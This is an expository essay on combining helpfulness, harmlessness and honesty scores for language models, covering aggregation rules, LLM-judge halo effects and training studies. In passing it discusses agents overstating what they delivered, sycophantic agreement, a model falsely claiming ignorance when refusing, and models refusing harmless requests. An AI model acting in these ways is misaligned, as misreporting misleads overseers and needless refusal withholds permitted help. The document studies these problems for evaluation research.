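A geometric mean can still mask a low score. A model with scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0 has a geometric mean of 0.794 and beats a model that gets 0.75 on everything. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing the geometric mean as "non-compensatory". Unlike with an arithmetic mean, the gain needed to offset a small loss depends on the scores. For model A, offsetting a small loss of honesty takes a gain in helpfulness 1.9 times as large. If A's honesty score were 0.05, the gain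 would have to be 19 times as large.

Rodríguez and Ravallion disagreed about whether a varying exchange rate improved the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. In 2010, the UN switched the index from an ordinary average to a geometric mean. Rodríguez, in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, defended the change by arguing that a country should care more about improving health after a health crisis than before it, which a fixed exchange rate rules out. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, calculated that under the new formula an extra year of life expectancy was worth $0.51 of income in Zimbabwe and $8,800 in Qatar. Rodríguez replied that the index measures people's capabilities, not the value of life, and that extra income adds very little to those capabilities in a rich country. Even so, few people would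 have chosen those two figures if asked directly.

A single zero makes a geometric mean zero regardless of the other scores, so evaluators usually replace it with a small number. The number they choose can greatly change the result. *The Token Efficiency Index* uses one billionth. With three equally weighted metrics, a model with a zero on one and perfect scores on the others would get 0.001. If the replacement were 0.05, the same model would get 0.37.

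The replacement is 0.05 in *VAHBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI agents that produce short video dramas. *VAHBench* scores agents with a weighted geometric mean, which includes an honesty check that penalises them for overstating what they delivered. But the formula first takes an ordinary average of honesty and reliability, so reliability can make up for dishonesty before the geometric mean can penalise it. That average then gets an exponent of only 1/4. An agent with a zero for honesty and perfect marks for everything else would get $100 \times 0.5^{1/4}$, or 84 out of 100.

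**Ranking by the worst property** removes compensation entirely. *A Reference-Free Score* compares this rule with both means for a system with four equally weighted scores. When three scores are 0.9 and the fourth is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.70, the geometric mean is 0.52 and the minimum is 0.1. But a single badly measured score can then determine the result. The rule also ignores everything except the minimum, so a model that gets 0.71 on all three properties beats one that gets 0.70 on helpfulness and 0.99 on the others. And it assumes that 0.7 means the same thing on every scale, which is hard to defend when one score is a win rate and another is a share of lies.

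Lonkar recommends **floors followed by ranking**, in which a system must meet a separate limit on every critical type of error before it is ranked. *ADMITBench* (2026), which evaluates advice from language models in industrial settings, works this way. An answer that fails any hard requirement gets no total score. The rest get a weighted sum in which the largest weight, 0.30, goes to the safety margin and the physical consequences of following the advice.

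This is the only rule in the table that can reject both models. Its first stage doesn't need an exchange rate between honesty and helpfulness, but somebody has to set the floor, and that choice can decide the outcome. Model A fails an honesty floor of 0.6 but passes a floor of 0.5 and then wins on the average as before.

Checking whether a model meets a floor also takes enough data. Lonkar would require the upper confidence bound on an error rate to meet the limit, because a system with no observed errors may still make some. If a model makes no errors in $n$ independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. For a model that refused all 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, the bound would be about 0.7%, which could support a limit of 1% but not 0.5%. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% would take about 2,995 tests without an error.

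**A strict priority order** ranks models by the most important property and uses the next one only to break ties. Huang and colleagues let the order depend on the scenario, which combines the task, the users and the level of risk. They define it as a rule for choosing a model's parameters, which keeps only the settings with the highest possible score on the first property, then the best of those on the second, then the best of what remains on the third. The same rule can rank finished models. If harmlessness comes first, model A wins by 0.05, regardless of its honesty. Exact ties are rare when scores have several decimal places, so the second and third properties hardly ever affect the ranking, and a lead of 0.001 on the first, which might be noise, would decide it.

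Huang and colleagues also give a relaxed version that allows some slack, $\varepsilon$. It finds the best available score on the top property, then the best score on the next property among models within $\varepsilon_1$ of that. It treats the third property the same way, with slack on both earlier ones. With 0.10 of slack on harmlessness, models A and B both remain eligible, and B wins on honesty.

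The slack sets a floor that depends on which models are being compared, so adding a model that nobody would choose can change the winner. Suppose a model E joins, with 0.90 on harmlessness and 0.30 on honesty. The cutoff for harmlessness rises to 0.80, which eliminates B, the previous winner. A then wins because it beats E on honesty. A fixed floor doesn't have this problem. It can also exclude every model if they are all too harmful, whereas the relaxed rule always produces a winner.

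### The case for one number

Choosing between models means trading off the three properties even when their scores are reported separately. Anyone who picks model B over model A accepts less helpfulness and slightly less harmlessness in return for more honesty. If that person's choices among a set of models are consistent, so that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C, then a single score can reproduce them, such as each model's rank from worst to best. The score may not be a weighted average, but the choices still imply a view about how much of one property is worth giving up for another.

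A published weighting at least lets other people see those views. Ravallion could work out the $0.51 figure only because the UN publishes its formula, and he argued that the tradeoffs are essential to understanding any composite index. Someone who compares three separate scores by gut feeling might give honesty a different weight each time, and nobody could check. A developer could choose a favourite model first and decide afterwards which property matters most.

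This is a strong argument for stating the weights but a much weaker one for withholding the separate scores, because readers who disagree with the weights need those scores to apply their own.

One reply is that priorities depend on what the model is for. Huang and colleagues would put helpfulness first for creative work and harmlessness first in education. They think experts may want fewer restrictions than the general public. Priorities can also change during a task. A financial adviser might need to put helpfulness first when discussing a client's goals, then honesty when explaining the risks of an investment. A novelist might reasonably choose model A and the financial adviser model B, so a single published ranking would mislead one of them. But this is an objection to using the same weights for everyone. A leaderboard could publish a weighting for each use, or let readers set their own.

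### Whether the values share a scale

A more fundamental reply is that no correct weights exist. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, applies the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, justice and honesty are often incommensurable, meaning that no common measure can rank them. On this view, more research would not reveal how much weight honesty should get relative to helpfulness. A weighted sum therefore resolves conflicts between such values arbitrarily, and an instruction to be helpful and harmless leaves them unresolved.

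The usual technical response is to drop the weights and keep every model that no other model dominates, a set known as the Pareto frontier. Models A and B would both be on it. Spizzirri considers this an improvement but points out that it only postpones the problem, because someone still has to choose one option, whether by an implicit weighting, an arbitrary pick or a human judgment. This concession supports much of the case for a single score. If someone has to choose anyway, the lack of a correct weighting is no reason to prefer a hidden one to a published one.

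Some comparisons are easy even without a common scale. Refusing to explain how to build a bomb is better than explaining it, even if nobody can measure how much helpfulness is lost. Incommensurability matters most in closer cases, such as the choice between A and B. It also affects some rules less than others. Dominance, floors and priority orders compare each property only with itself. Both kinds of mean and the worst-property rule need some way to compare honesty with helpfulness. Someone persuaded by Berlin could still use a floor, and could treat the weights in an average as a policy that its adopter must defend, rather than as a measurement.

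Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, are more concerned with who decides what counts as helpful, harmless and honest. They argue that developers left the three terms vague and often let crowdworkers interpret them, even though those workers have an incentive to guess what their employers want and don't represent the range of people who will use the models. Any weighting of harmlessness against helpfulness then reflects those guesses. They also see a risk of paternalism when developers decide, without involving users or their representatives, which requests a model should refuse.

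The critique by Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues applies to separate scores as well as to averages. A model that refuses harmless requests about an oppressed minority may reinforce the prejudice that the subject is unfit for discussion. The refusal is unhelpful and may also be harmful, but a test that counts every refusal as safe would give it full marks for harmlessness, and reporting that score separately would not correct the error. They also object to asking raters which of two answers is less harmful, because both may be harmful. This is a good reason to prefer fixed minimum standards to rules that always pick a winner.

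Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues want the people involved to negotiate safety criteria for each context of use, and they favour smaller models with limited purposes over general ones. Negotiation would make the weights and floors more legitimate, and a narrow purpose would make them easier to agree on, but neither would remove the need for them. A school and its parents might agree that a tutoring model must never give dangerous advice, but they would still have to decide how many wrong answers to tolerate from a model that explains things well.

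## Experiments on judges: one rubric pass against separate scoring

Weights and floors are only useful if the scores they apply to measure different things. The scores may not do so if a halo effect leads a judge to mark an answer too high for honesty, which could happen with the polite but dishonest refusal in the fireworks example. Researchers have looked for this problem by comparing a judge's marks for different criteria, deliberately damaging one aspect of a text, and asking about each criterion in a separate call.

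### Five criteria in one call

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. An LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, in most runs an early version of GPT-4. In their version, the judge decides in a single call which answer is better on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, giving a brief reason for each, then considers how much each criterion should count for that query and gives an overall verdict. All six judgments use a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The prompt tells the judge not to mix the criteria.

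The four main judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-Turbo from OpenAI and two open models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. Averaged over the four judges, the rank correlation between scores was above 0.93 for most pairs of the five criteria, where 1 means two criteria produce exactly the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Taken at face value, this means the five scores give little more information than a single score would.

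### Whether the verdict follows from the criteria

Feuer and colleagues propose two diagnostics. Schematic adherence measures how well the criterion scores predict the overall verdict. If $f_{ij}$ is the score for criterion $j$ in judgment $i$, and $o_i$ is the overall verdict, they fit the regression

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the weight that criterion $j$ received in practice, and $\epsilon_i$ is the part of the verdict that the criteria leave unexplained. A second version adds squared scores and products of pairs, so that it can capture a rule such as counting style only when the answer is correct. The fit of either version is

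$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

where $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted verdict and $\bar{o}$ is the average verdict. An $R^2$ of 1 means that the verdict always follows from the criterion scores. The unexplained share is $1 - R^2$, using whichever version fits better.

| Judge | Best $R^2$ | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.554 | 44.6% |
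| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

An evaluator who published only DeepSeek-R1-32B's overall verdicts would be publishing results only weakly related to the rubric. But the unexplained share overstates how often judges ignore their instructions, because the prompt has the judge choose weights for each query. A judge that did this perfectly might weight correctness heavily for a coding question and style heavily for a poem, and a regression with one set of weights would leave that difference unexplained.

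Unreadable scores also add noise, because the software recorded them as "no preference". Without reasoning, about 13% to 21% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores were unreadable, compared with 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. Judges also vary from one run to the next. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) measures that variation separately by running the judge five times.

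The unexplained share almost disappears when Arena-Hard Auto turns the verdicts into a leaderboard. It converts them into wins and losses and fits one Elo-style rating per model, after which the linear regression explains 99.8% of the variation. Feuer and colleagues argue that this conversion hides the uncertainty in the raw verdicts. Some of the improvement in fit probably comes from averaging, since each model gets hundreds of verdicts and random errors largely cancel. Averaging cannot remove a bias that pushes every verdict the same way, such as a preference for a certain style.

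### Style over facts

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had already looked for that bias in *Style Outweighs Substance*, using the same five criteria. They used correctness and completeness to represent honesty, safety to represent harmlessness, and completeness, conciseness and style to represent helpfulness. They then measured how closely each criterion's scores tracked the overall scores, averaging over four judges that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

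| Criterion | Rank correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 1.000 |
| Completeness | 0.964 |
| Correctness | 0.906 |
| Safety | 0.827 |
| Conciseness | 0.097 |

The conciseness result is evidence against a complete halo effect. If one general impression determined every mark, the conciseness scores would have tracked the overall score too. Judges can evidently recognise that an answer is long-winded and still prefer it.

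In a second experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged the top-scoring model's answers again after they had been altered. Reversing or changing one important fact in each answer cut the overall score by 13%. Rewriting the answers in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone, with instructions to keep the facts intact, cut it by 96%. Compressing them cut it by 63%, and making the wording repetitive cut it by 8%.

These changes are not equally large, because sarcasm affects a whole answer while a wrong fact may occupy one sentence. But most people who rely on an answer would rather it be rude than wrong, and the judge penalised rudeness about seven times as much as factual errors. The experiment reports only the overall score, so we can't tell whether the judge missed the errors or noticed them and gave them little weight. Separate scores would help only if the judge noticed the errors.

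The evidence that judges put style above safety is weaker. No one tested whether making the answers unsafe changed the judges' scores. Safety scores were nearly identical for most models, so tiny differences determined their ranking, and a lower correlation may only mean that few of the queries were dangerous.

The preference for style may also come from people. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard Auto's results correlated at 0.81 with those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better answer, but at only 0.40 with those of HELM, a collection of tests that mostly have known answers. An LLM judge that imitates human votes well could reproduce their faults.

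### Whether the criteria are distinct

The second diagnostic in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, psychometric validity, draws on questionnaire design. It tests whether each criterion gives consistent results and whether different criteria give different results.

Cronbach's alpha measures consistency. If $X_{ij}$ is the score for criterion $i$ on query $j$, and there are $n$ queries,

$$\alpha_i = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(X_{ij})}{\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_j X_{ij}\right)}\right)$$

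It is high when scores for a criterion on one query tend to agree with scores for the same criterion on other queries.

Two further measures test distinctness. The cross-loading ratio uses factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying influences behind many scores. If $\lambda_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between criterion $i$ and influence $j$, the ratio compares the criterion's link to its own influence with its strongest link to any other:

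$$\mathrm{CLR}_i = \frac{\lambda_{ii}}{\max_{j \neq i} |\lambda_{ij}|}$$

A ratio of 1 means no separation and 2 means strong separation. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) compares correlations across criteria with correlations within them:

$$\mathrm{HTMT}_{ij} = \frac{|r|_{ij}}{\sqrt{|r|_{ii}\,|r|_{jj}}}$$

Here $|r|_{ij}$ is the average size of the correlation between scores for criterion $i$ and scores for criterion $j$. When the ratio is near 1, a correctness score on one query predicts style on another query about as well as it predicts correctness. By convention, a ratio above 0.85 means that two criteria overlap too much.

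Feuer and colleagues rescale all three measures to run from 0 to 1, with higher always better, and combine them. The main text describes a simple average. The appendix gives a more elaborate formula:

$$V_i = (1 - \phi_i)\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha_i^{*} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,H\!\left(\mathrm{CLR}_i^{*}, \mathrm{HTMT}_i^{*}\right)\right]$$

The stars mark rescaled values, $\phi_i$ is the share of missing scores, and $H$ is the harmonic mean, which is low if either value is low. The benchmark's validity is the average of $V_i$ over the five criteria.

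The judges were consistent, with an alpha of at least 0.9 for most criteria, though some judges were less consistent on safety. Separation was poor because each criterion's scores were strongly linked to the influences behind the others. An index that combines consistency and separation can hide this difference. A judge that consistently gave all five criteria the same mark would get 1 for consistency and 0 for separation, for a combined score of 0.5. As with the HHH averages, the index's components are best read separately.

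GPT-3.5-Turbo also left safety unscored in 33% of its judgments, often writing "N/A". The index counts these omissions as failures, but "N/A" may be correct for a query with no safety issue. A judge that must score safety anyway has little to base the score on except the answer's general quality.

### Halo or generally better models

High correlations can arise without any halo, because some models are better at nearly everything. One of the sets of models that Feuer and colleagues compared ranges from OPT-125M, a very small model from 2022, to GPT-4. Even a perfect judge would find GPT-4 more correct, more complete and better written than OPT-125M.

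A simple model shows how much the choice of models matters. Suppose a model's score on each criterion is its general ability plus an unrelated strength specific to that criterion. If general ability has a standard deviation of $g$ across the models and each specific strength has a standard deviation of $s$, the correlation between any two criteria is

$$r = \frac{g^2}{g^2 + s^2}$$

If the judge makes no errors and the models vary four times as much in general ability as in specific strengths, $r$ is 0.94. Among models of more similar ability, with $g$ equal to $s$, it is 0.50. The first case resembles testing old and new models together, and the second resembles a choice a developer might face between two current models.

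The rubric itself adds some overlap between the scores. Its definition of correctness includes following the user's instructions about style and formatting. It also includes a note to the judge that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

To separate halo from real quality, researchers need pairs of answers that differ in one property only. Let $M_k(x)$ be the judge's score for answer $x$ on criterion $k$, and let $p_j(x)$ be the same answer with property $j$ damaged. The average leakage from property $j$ to criterion $k$ over $N$ answers is

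$$L_{jk} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[M_k(x_n) - M_k(p_j(x_n))\right]$$

If the damage does not affect property $k$, $L_{jk}$ should be zero. Differences between models cannot affect it, because both versions come from the same answer. For the fireworks refusal, a researcher could replace the false claim of ignorance with a frank refusal and keep everything else. The honesty score should then rise while the harmlessness score stays the same. Running the test with one call for all criteria, and again with a separate call for each, would show how much of the leakage comes from the single pass.

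### Damaging one aspect of a text

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on generated text. They had GPT-4 damage each of 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and table descriptions in 18 ways, such as adding spelling mistakes or contradicting the source. LLM judges then scored the original and damaged versions on 11 criteria. Forty human annotators checked a sample to establish which criteria each kind of damage should affect. When they had detailed definitions, their judgments matched expectations 94.4% of the time.

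The table below gives the average drop in GPT-3.5's scores for four kinds of damage, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Damage | Fluency | Grammar | Agreement with the source | No unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 3.65 | 1.22 | 0.48 |
| A contradicted fact | 2.80 | 2.78 | 3.68 | 3.41 |
| Unsupported extra detail | 0.27 | 0.41 | 1.18 | 2.17 |
| Uncommon phrases | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

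A contradicted fact lowered the fluency score by 2.80 points, although a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. In one example, the original summary says that other brands are better than Apple. The damaged version, which is no harder to read, says that Apple is the best brand. But unsupported detail barely affected the fluency score, so the effect depends on the type of fault.

When Hu and colleagues tried other judges, GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at noticing the intended damage but worse at keeping it from affecting unrelated scores. Prometheus, an open model trained for grading, did worst at both. Telling a judge to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. Asking it to list relevant faults first, or to check its own evaluation, did not reliably fix the problem either. The pattern persisted when the researchers left the criterion blank, which suggests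 that the judges fall back on a general idea of good writing.

These judges scored each criterion by itself, so the leakage cannot have come from putting all the criteria in one call. Separate calls therefore don't fully prevent it. The models are old, and newer judges may show less leakage, but GPT-4's results are a reason not to assume that greater capability alone reduces it.

### Asking about each criterion separately

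Feuer and colleagues also tested whether scoring the criteria in a single pass caused their results. When judges scored correctness, conciseness and style in isolation, the numerical scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. The researchers concluded that the single pass was not the cause.

This is more reassuring for someone who wants a leaderboard than for someone who wants to apply a floor, because a floor compares the score itself with a fixed number. If the score changes a lot when the criteria are separated, a model may pass or fail depending on how the evaluator arranged the calls. The test also left out safety, where a falsely reassuring score could do the most damage. The models ranged from OPT-125M to GPT-4, and such large differences in ability make a ranking hard to change.

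Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report a larger and more recent comparison in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They mainly study whether cheap classifiers can replace LLM judges, but they also ran three LLM judges both in one rubric pass and with separate scoring. The judges evaluated 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from nine datasets, covering chemistry answers, health advice, learners' essays, dialogue and general chatbot replies. Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often each judge gave the same mark as the human raters.

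Of 27 comparisons between a single pass and separate calls, four showed a statistically significant difference, 16 were equivalent to within five percentage points, and seven were inconclusive. Two of the significant differences favoured the single pass, both on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners. The other two favoured separate calls, with GPT-5.6 Luna losing 5.3 points in a single pass on LFQA, a set of long answers to everyday questions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash losing 4.5 on HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot replies. Only the gains on ELLIPSE remained significant after the main correction for multiple comparisons.

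The table shows the single pass's accuracy minus that of separate calls, in percentage points.

| Judge | All nine datasets | ELLIPSE | Without ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 | +5.9 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 | +6.1 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 | −1.5 | +1.2 |

Without ELLIPSE, none of the differences is distinguishable from zero. The two runs took place eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could have contributed to the differences. The results show no sign that a single pass makes judges much less accurate overall.

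Accuracy against human labels is an imperfect test for the halo effect, though, because human raters show it too. In HelpSteer2, human scores for correctness correlate at 0.94 with those for helpfulness. If part of that correlation comes from a halo effect, a judge with the same bias would look more accurate than one that scored the two independently. Accuracy on HelpSteer2 is also hard to interpret because always predicting the same scores, without reading the replies, gave 60.0% accuracy, while the three LLM judges got between 39.2% and 54.6% with separate calls.

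Rao and Callison-Burch's results also weaken the argument that separate calls cost too much. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, depending on the judge. Most of the cost came from the text the judge generated, including its reasoning, and the judge has to consider every criterion either way.

### Judges' halo compared with people's

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo more directly in a study of essay scoring, preregistering the hypotheses and analysis before the main data collection. Twelve LLM judges scored Brazilian exam essays in Portuguese on five skills, and 11 of them also scored essays in English.

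Good essays tend to score well on every skill, so a raw correlation would exaggerate the halo. Sunkavalli first fitted a model of the expected scores:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = Q - J - D - T - L_k$$

The left side compares the probability of score level $k$ with that of the level below. It depends on the quality of the essay ($Q$), the judge's strictness ($J$), the difficulty of the skill ($D$), the repetition of the scoring ($T$) and the difficulty of reaching that level ($L_k$). Halo is the average correlation between skills in the part of the scores that the model fails to predict. If a judge gives an essay higher marks than the model predicts for both grammar and argument, this correlation rises.

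When Sunkavalli had LLM judges score the same English essays on the same traits as trained people, the judges showed less halo than the people. The earlier, preregistered comparison had seemed to show more halo in the judges, 0.264 on average against 0.148, but the judges had scored Portuguese essays and the people had scored English ones on different skills.

| Essay set | LLM judges, range (median) | Two human raters |
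|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07–0.36 (0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27–0.58 (0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge had more halo than the more halo-prone person on either set. Sunkavalli still regards the question as open, because the second comparison was not preregistered and began after the first result was known. The measure is also unstable, since the same human raters scored 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model included only people and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the judges. The study gives no credible evidence that LLM judges have more halo than people, but it doesn't show that they have little.

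It also contains the best direct evidence for separate calls. Six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 essays with one call per skill. Their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. That drop of about half is large enough to take seriously, although this test was exploratory too, and separate calls might lower the correlation partly by adding unrelated random errors to each score.

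This result is compatible with the stable rankings and accuracy in the other two studies. Halo can make a model's scores too similar to one another without changing which model comes first or how often a judge matches human labels. For a general leaderboard, a single pass is probably good enough. Someone looking for a model that gained on one property while losing on another needs the differences between the scores, which halo shrinks, so separate calls look worth the extra compute.

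### How much of the evidence concerns honesty or harmlessness

Most of these experiments tested general quality, and the criteria closest to honesty measured truthfulness or agreement with a source.

| Study | Closest to honesty | Closest to harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Feuer and colleagues (2024) | Correctness | Safety, with no deliberately unsafe answers |
| Feuer and colleagues (2025) | Correctness | Safety, but not when scored in isolation |
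| Hu and colleagues | Agreement with a source text | None |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Correctness | Checks on health advice |
| Sunkavalli | None | None |

None of these studies compared a model's statements with its beliefs, as MASK does, and a judge that sees only the answer usually cannot make that comparison. The answer's tone may then influence an honesty score more than it would a grammar score. We therefore cannot use the essay results to estimate how large a halo effect to expect between honesty and harmlessness, and none of the studies tested that pair with matched answers.

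### One harm score or two

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *SciHazard*, a benchmark of dangerous scientific requests, that "harmful" combines two questions. One is whether someone could carry out the instructions (executability), and the other is whether the answer adds dangerous knowledge beyond what is already easy to find (net-new risk).

Three doctoral candidates with relevant expertise rated responses to 173 high-risk queries. They scored executability and net-new risk separately, then gave one holistic score for harm. Li and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

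| Score | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| Executability | 0.811 |
| Net-new risk | 0.768 |
| One holistic harm score | 0.568 |
| Composite calculated by formula | 0.832 |

The experts agreed much more on the two parts than on the holistic score, probably because they weighted the parts differently. One expert might be more worried by complete instructions for a minor hazard, and another by a vague but novel idea for a weapon. They gave the holistic score last, so they had already thought about both parts and still disagreed. The order could also have made the holistic score less reliable, because each response took about an hour and a half to annotate and tired raters may be less careful. Li and colleagues did not reverse the order to check.

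The high agreement on the composite is less impressive than it looks. Its formula is

$$S = H_q \cdot R \cdot \frac{E + N}{8}$$

where $E$ and $N$ are the executability and net-new risk scores from 1 to 4, $H_q$ is the severity of the query from 1 to 5, and $R$ is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise. The benchmark fixes $H_q$ in advance, so all three experts' composites share it, which raises their agreement automatically. The fairer comparison is between 0.568 for the holistic score and roughly 0.8 for each part.

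Like any average, the composite can also give very different answers the same score. For the same query, an answer with $E = 4$ and $N = 1$ scores the same as one with $E = 1$ and $N = 4$, although the first is a workable recipe from public sources and the second is new knowledge that nobody can yet use. A laboratory and a search company might disagree about which answer is more worrying.

This part of the study involved people, so splitting a score may not help an LLM judge as much. The automated version agreed with the experts better than a judge that scored each part directly, but it also used checklists and web searches, which may explain much of the gain. Splitting alone does not protect a harm score from superficial changes. Scores from StrongREJECT, an older grader that also breaks harm into components, fell by 54% when the researchers added safety warnings without removing the harmful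 content.

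## Training experiments: do honesty and harmlessness move apart?

An average can hide a loss of honesty behind a gain in harmlessness only if the two sometimes move in opposite directions. If they always rose and fell together, testing either one would show the direction of both. Researchers can check whether they do by measuring a model's honesty and harmlessness separately before and after each stage of training.

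Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, did this with four small open models. Three were Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), and the fourth was Llama-7B. The training data, from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, had about 100,000 prompts, each with one answer a rater chose and one the rater rejected.

The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains a model to imitate the chosen answers. If $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $\pi(y_w \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives that answer, SFT minimises

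$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

The rejected answer, $y_l$, does not appear in this formula. SFT therefore trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, including any faults they share with the rejected ones.

Li and colleagues then trained two copies of each model separately. One copy went through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Its reward model picked the answer that raters preferred 69% of the time. The other copy went through DPO, which minimises

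$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model after the first stage, and $\beta$ controls how far the new model may drift from it. Unlike SFT, DPO also uses the rejected answer.

The table compares the models before any of this training with the same models after PPO or DPO.

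| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | 983 descriptions of wrong actions | Share not recognised as wrong fell from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) and 40.3% (DPO) |
| Truthfulness | 817 multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions | Accuracy fell by 25% |
| Stereotypes | 1,152 biased statements | Share agreed with rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8 |
| Privacy | 1,800 requests for details that the user had just called private | Leakage rose by 12% |
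| Toxicity | About 1,200 unfinished sentences that tend to draw abusive completions | Little change |

The percentage changes appear to be relative. Li and colleagues describe the moral-judgement result as a 31% improvement, which matches a fall from 56.8% to about 39%. If the TruthfulQA change is also relative, a model that began with 40% accuracy would end with 30%, not 15%.

SFT caused most of the loss of truthfulness and most of the increase in agreement with stereotypes, while PPO and DPO caused most of the privacy leakage. Toxicity rose slightly during SFT and fell afterwards. The data may explain this, since 5.7% of the chosen answers were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. A model could learn some toxicity by imitating the chosen answers during SFT, then lose some when later training contrasts them with the rejected ones.

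### What an average would have shown

An average would have hidden the loss of truthfulness with some tests of harmlessness but not with others. The table below pairs truthfulness with each of the other four results, counting improvements as positive.

| Measure of harmlessness | Its change | Change in truthfulness | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | +31% | −25% | +3% |
| Toxicity | About 0% | −25% | About −12.5% |
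| Privacy | −12% | −25% | −18.5% |
| Stereotypes | −150% | −25% | −87.5% |

Moral judgement is the only measure that would have hidden the loss in truthfulness. Averaging the two would have shown a small improvement. The average would also rise if the changes were measured in percentage points instead of relative terms. The share of wrong actions that the models recognised rose by 17.5 percentage points on average, so the mean of the two scores would rise whenever accuracy on TruthfulQA started below 70%, which is a safe assumption for models this small on questions designed to mislead.

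The five changes would have averaged out to a fall of about 31%, mostly because of the stereotypes. A reader would have known from this average that something was wrong, but not that truthfulness was part of it. The experiment therefore gives one clear example of masking, which depends on the moral-judgement test.

### Doubts about the moral-judgement and truthfulness results

The moral-judgement test has a serious weakness: every action in it is wrong, so "yes" is always the right answer to "Is this action morally wrong?" In the stereotype test, "yes" is always the wrong answer to "Do you agree with this statement?" Performance improved on the first test and worsened on the second, as it would if a model had simply learned to say "yes" more often.

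Li and colleagues suggest that the stereotype result comes from sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, but they treat the moral-judgement result as a real improvement. Adding some innocent actions to the test would have helped to show whether the model had better judgement or just a habit of saying yes, since only better judgement would lead it to answer no for those actions.

Even if a model's moral judgement really improves, the model may not become more harmless, because it can recognise that theft is wrong and still explain how to steal from a shop. None of the five tests measures attack success rate.

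The truthfulness result has problems too. The models had to repeat the correct option from a list, and an answer that repeats none of the options presumably counts as wrong. Before training, between 91.8% and 100% of answers followed the format, depending on the model. Li and colleagues do not give these figures for the trained models, so accuracy may have fallen partly because the models had learned to chat instead of repeating an option. One of their sample answers combines the number of the correct option with the words of a false one. Lower accuracy on TruthfulQA also means that a model is less truthful, but not necessarily less honest.

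Still, there is independent evidence that ordinary SFT can make a model less accurate. Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 simple questions that Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model, answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on correct answers to other trivia questions, including about a quarter that it was very unlikely to know. Its accuracy on the simple questions fell from 100% to 87.7%. They suspect that training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up.

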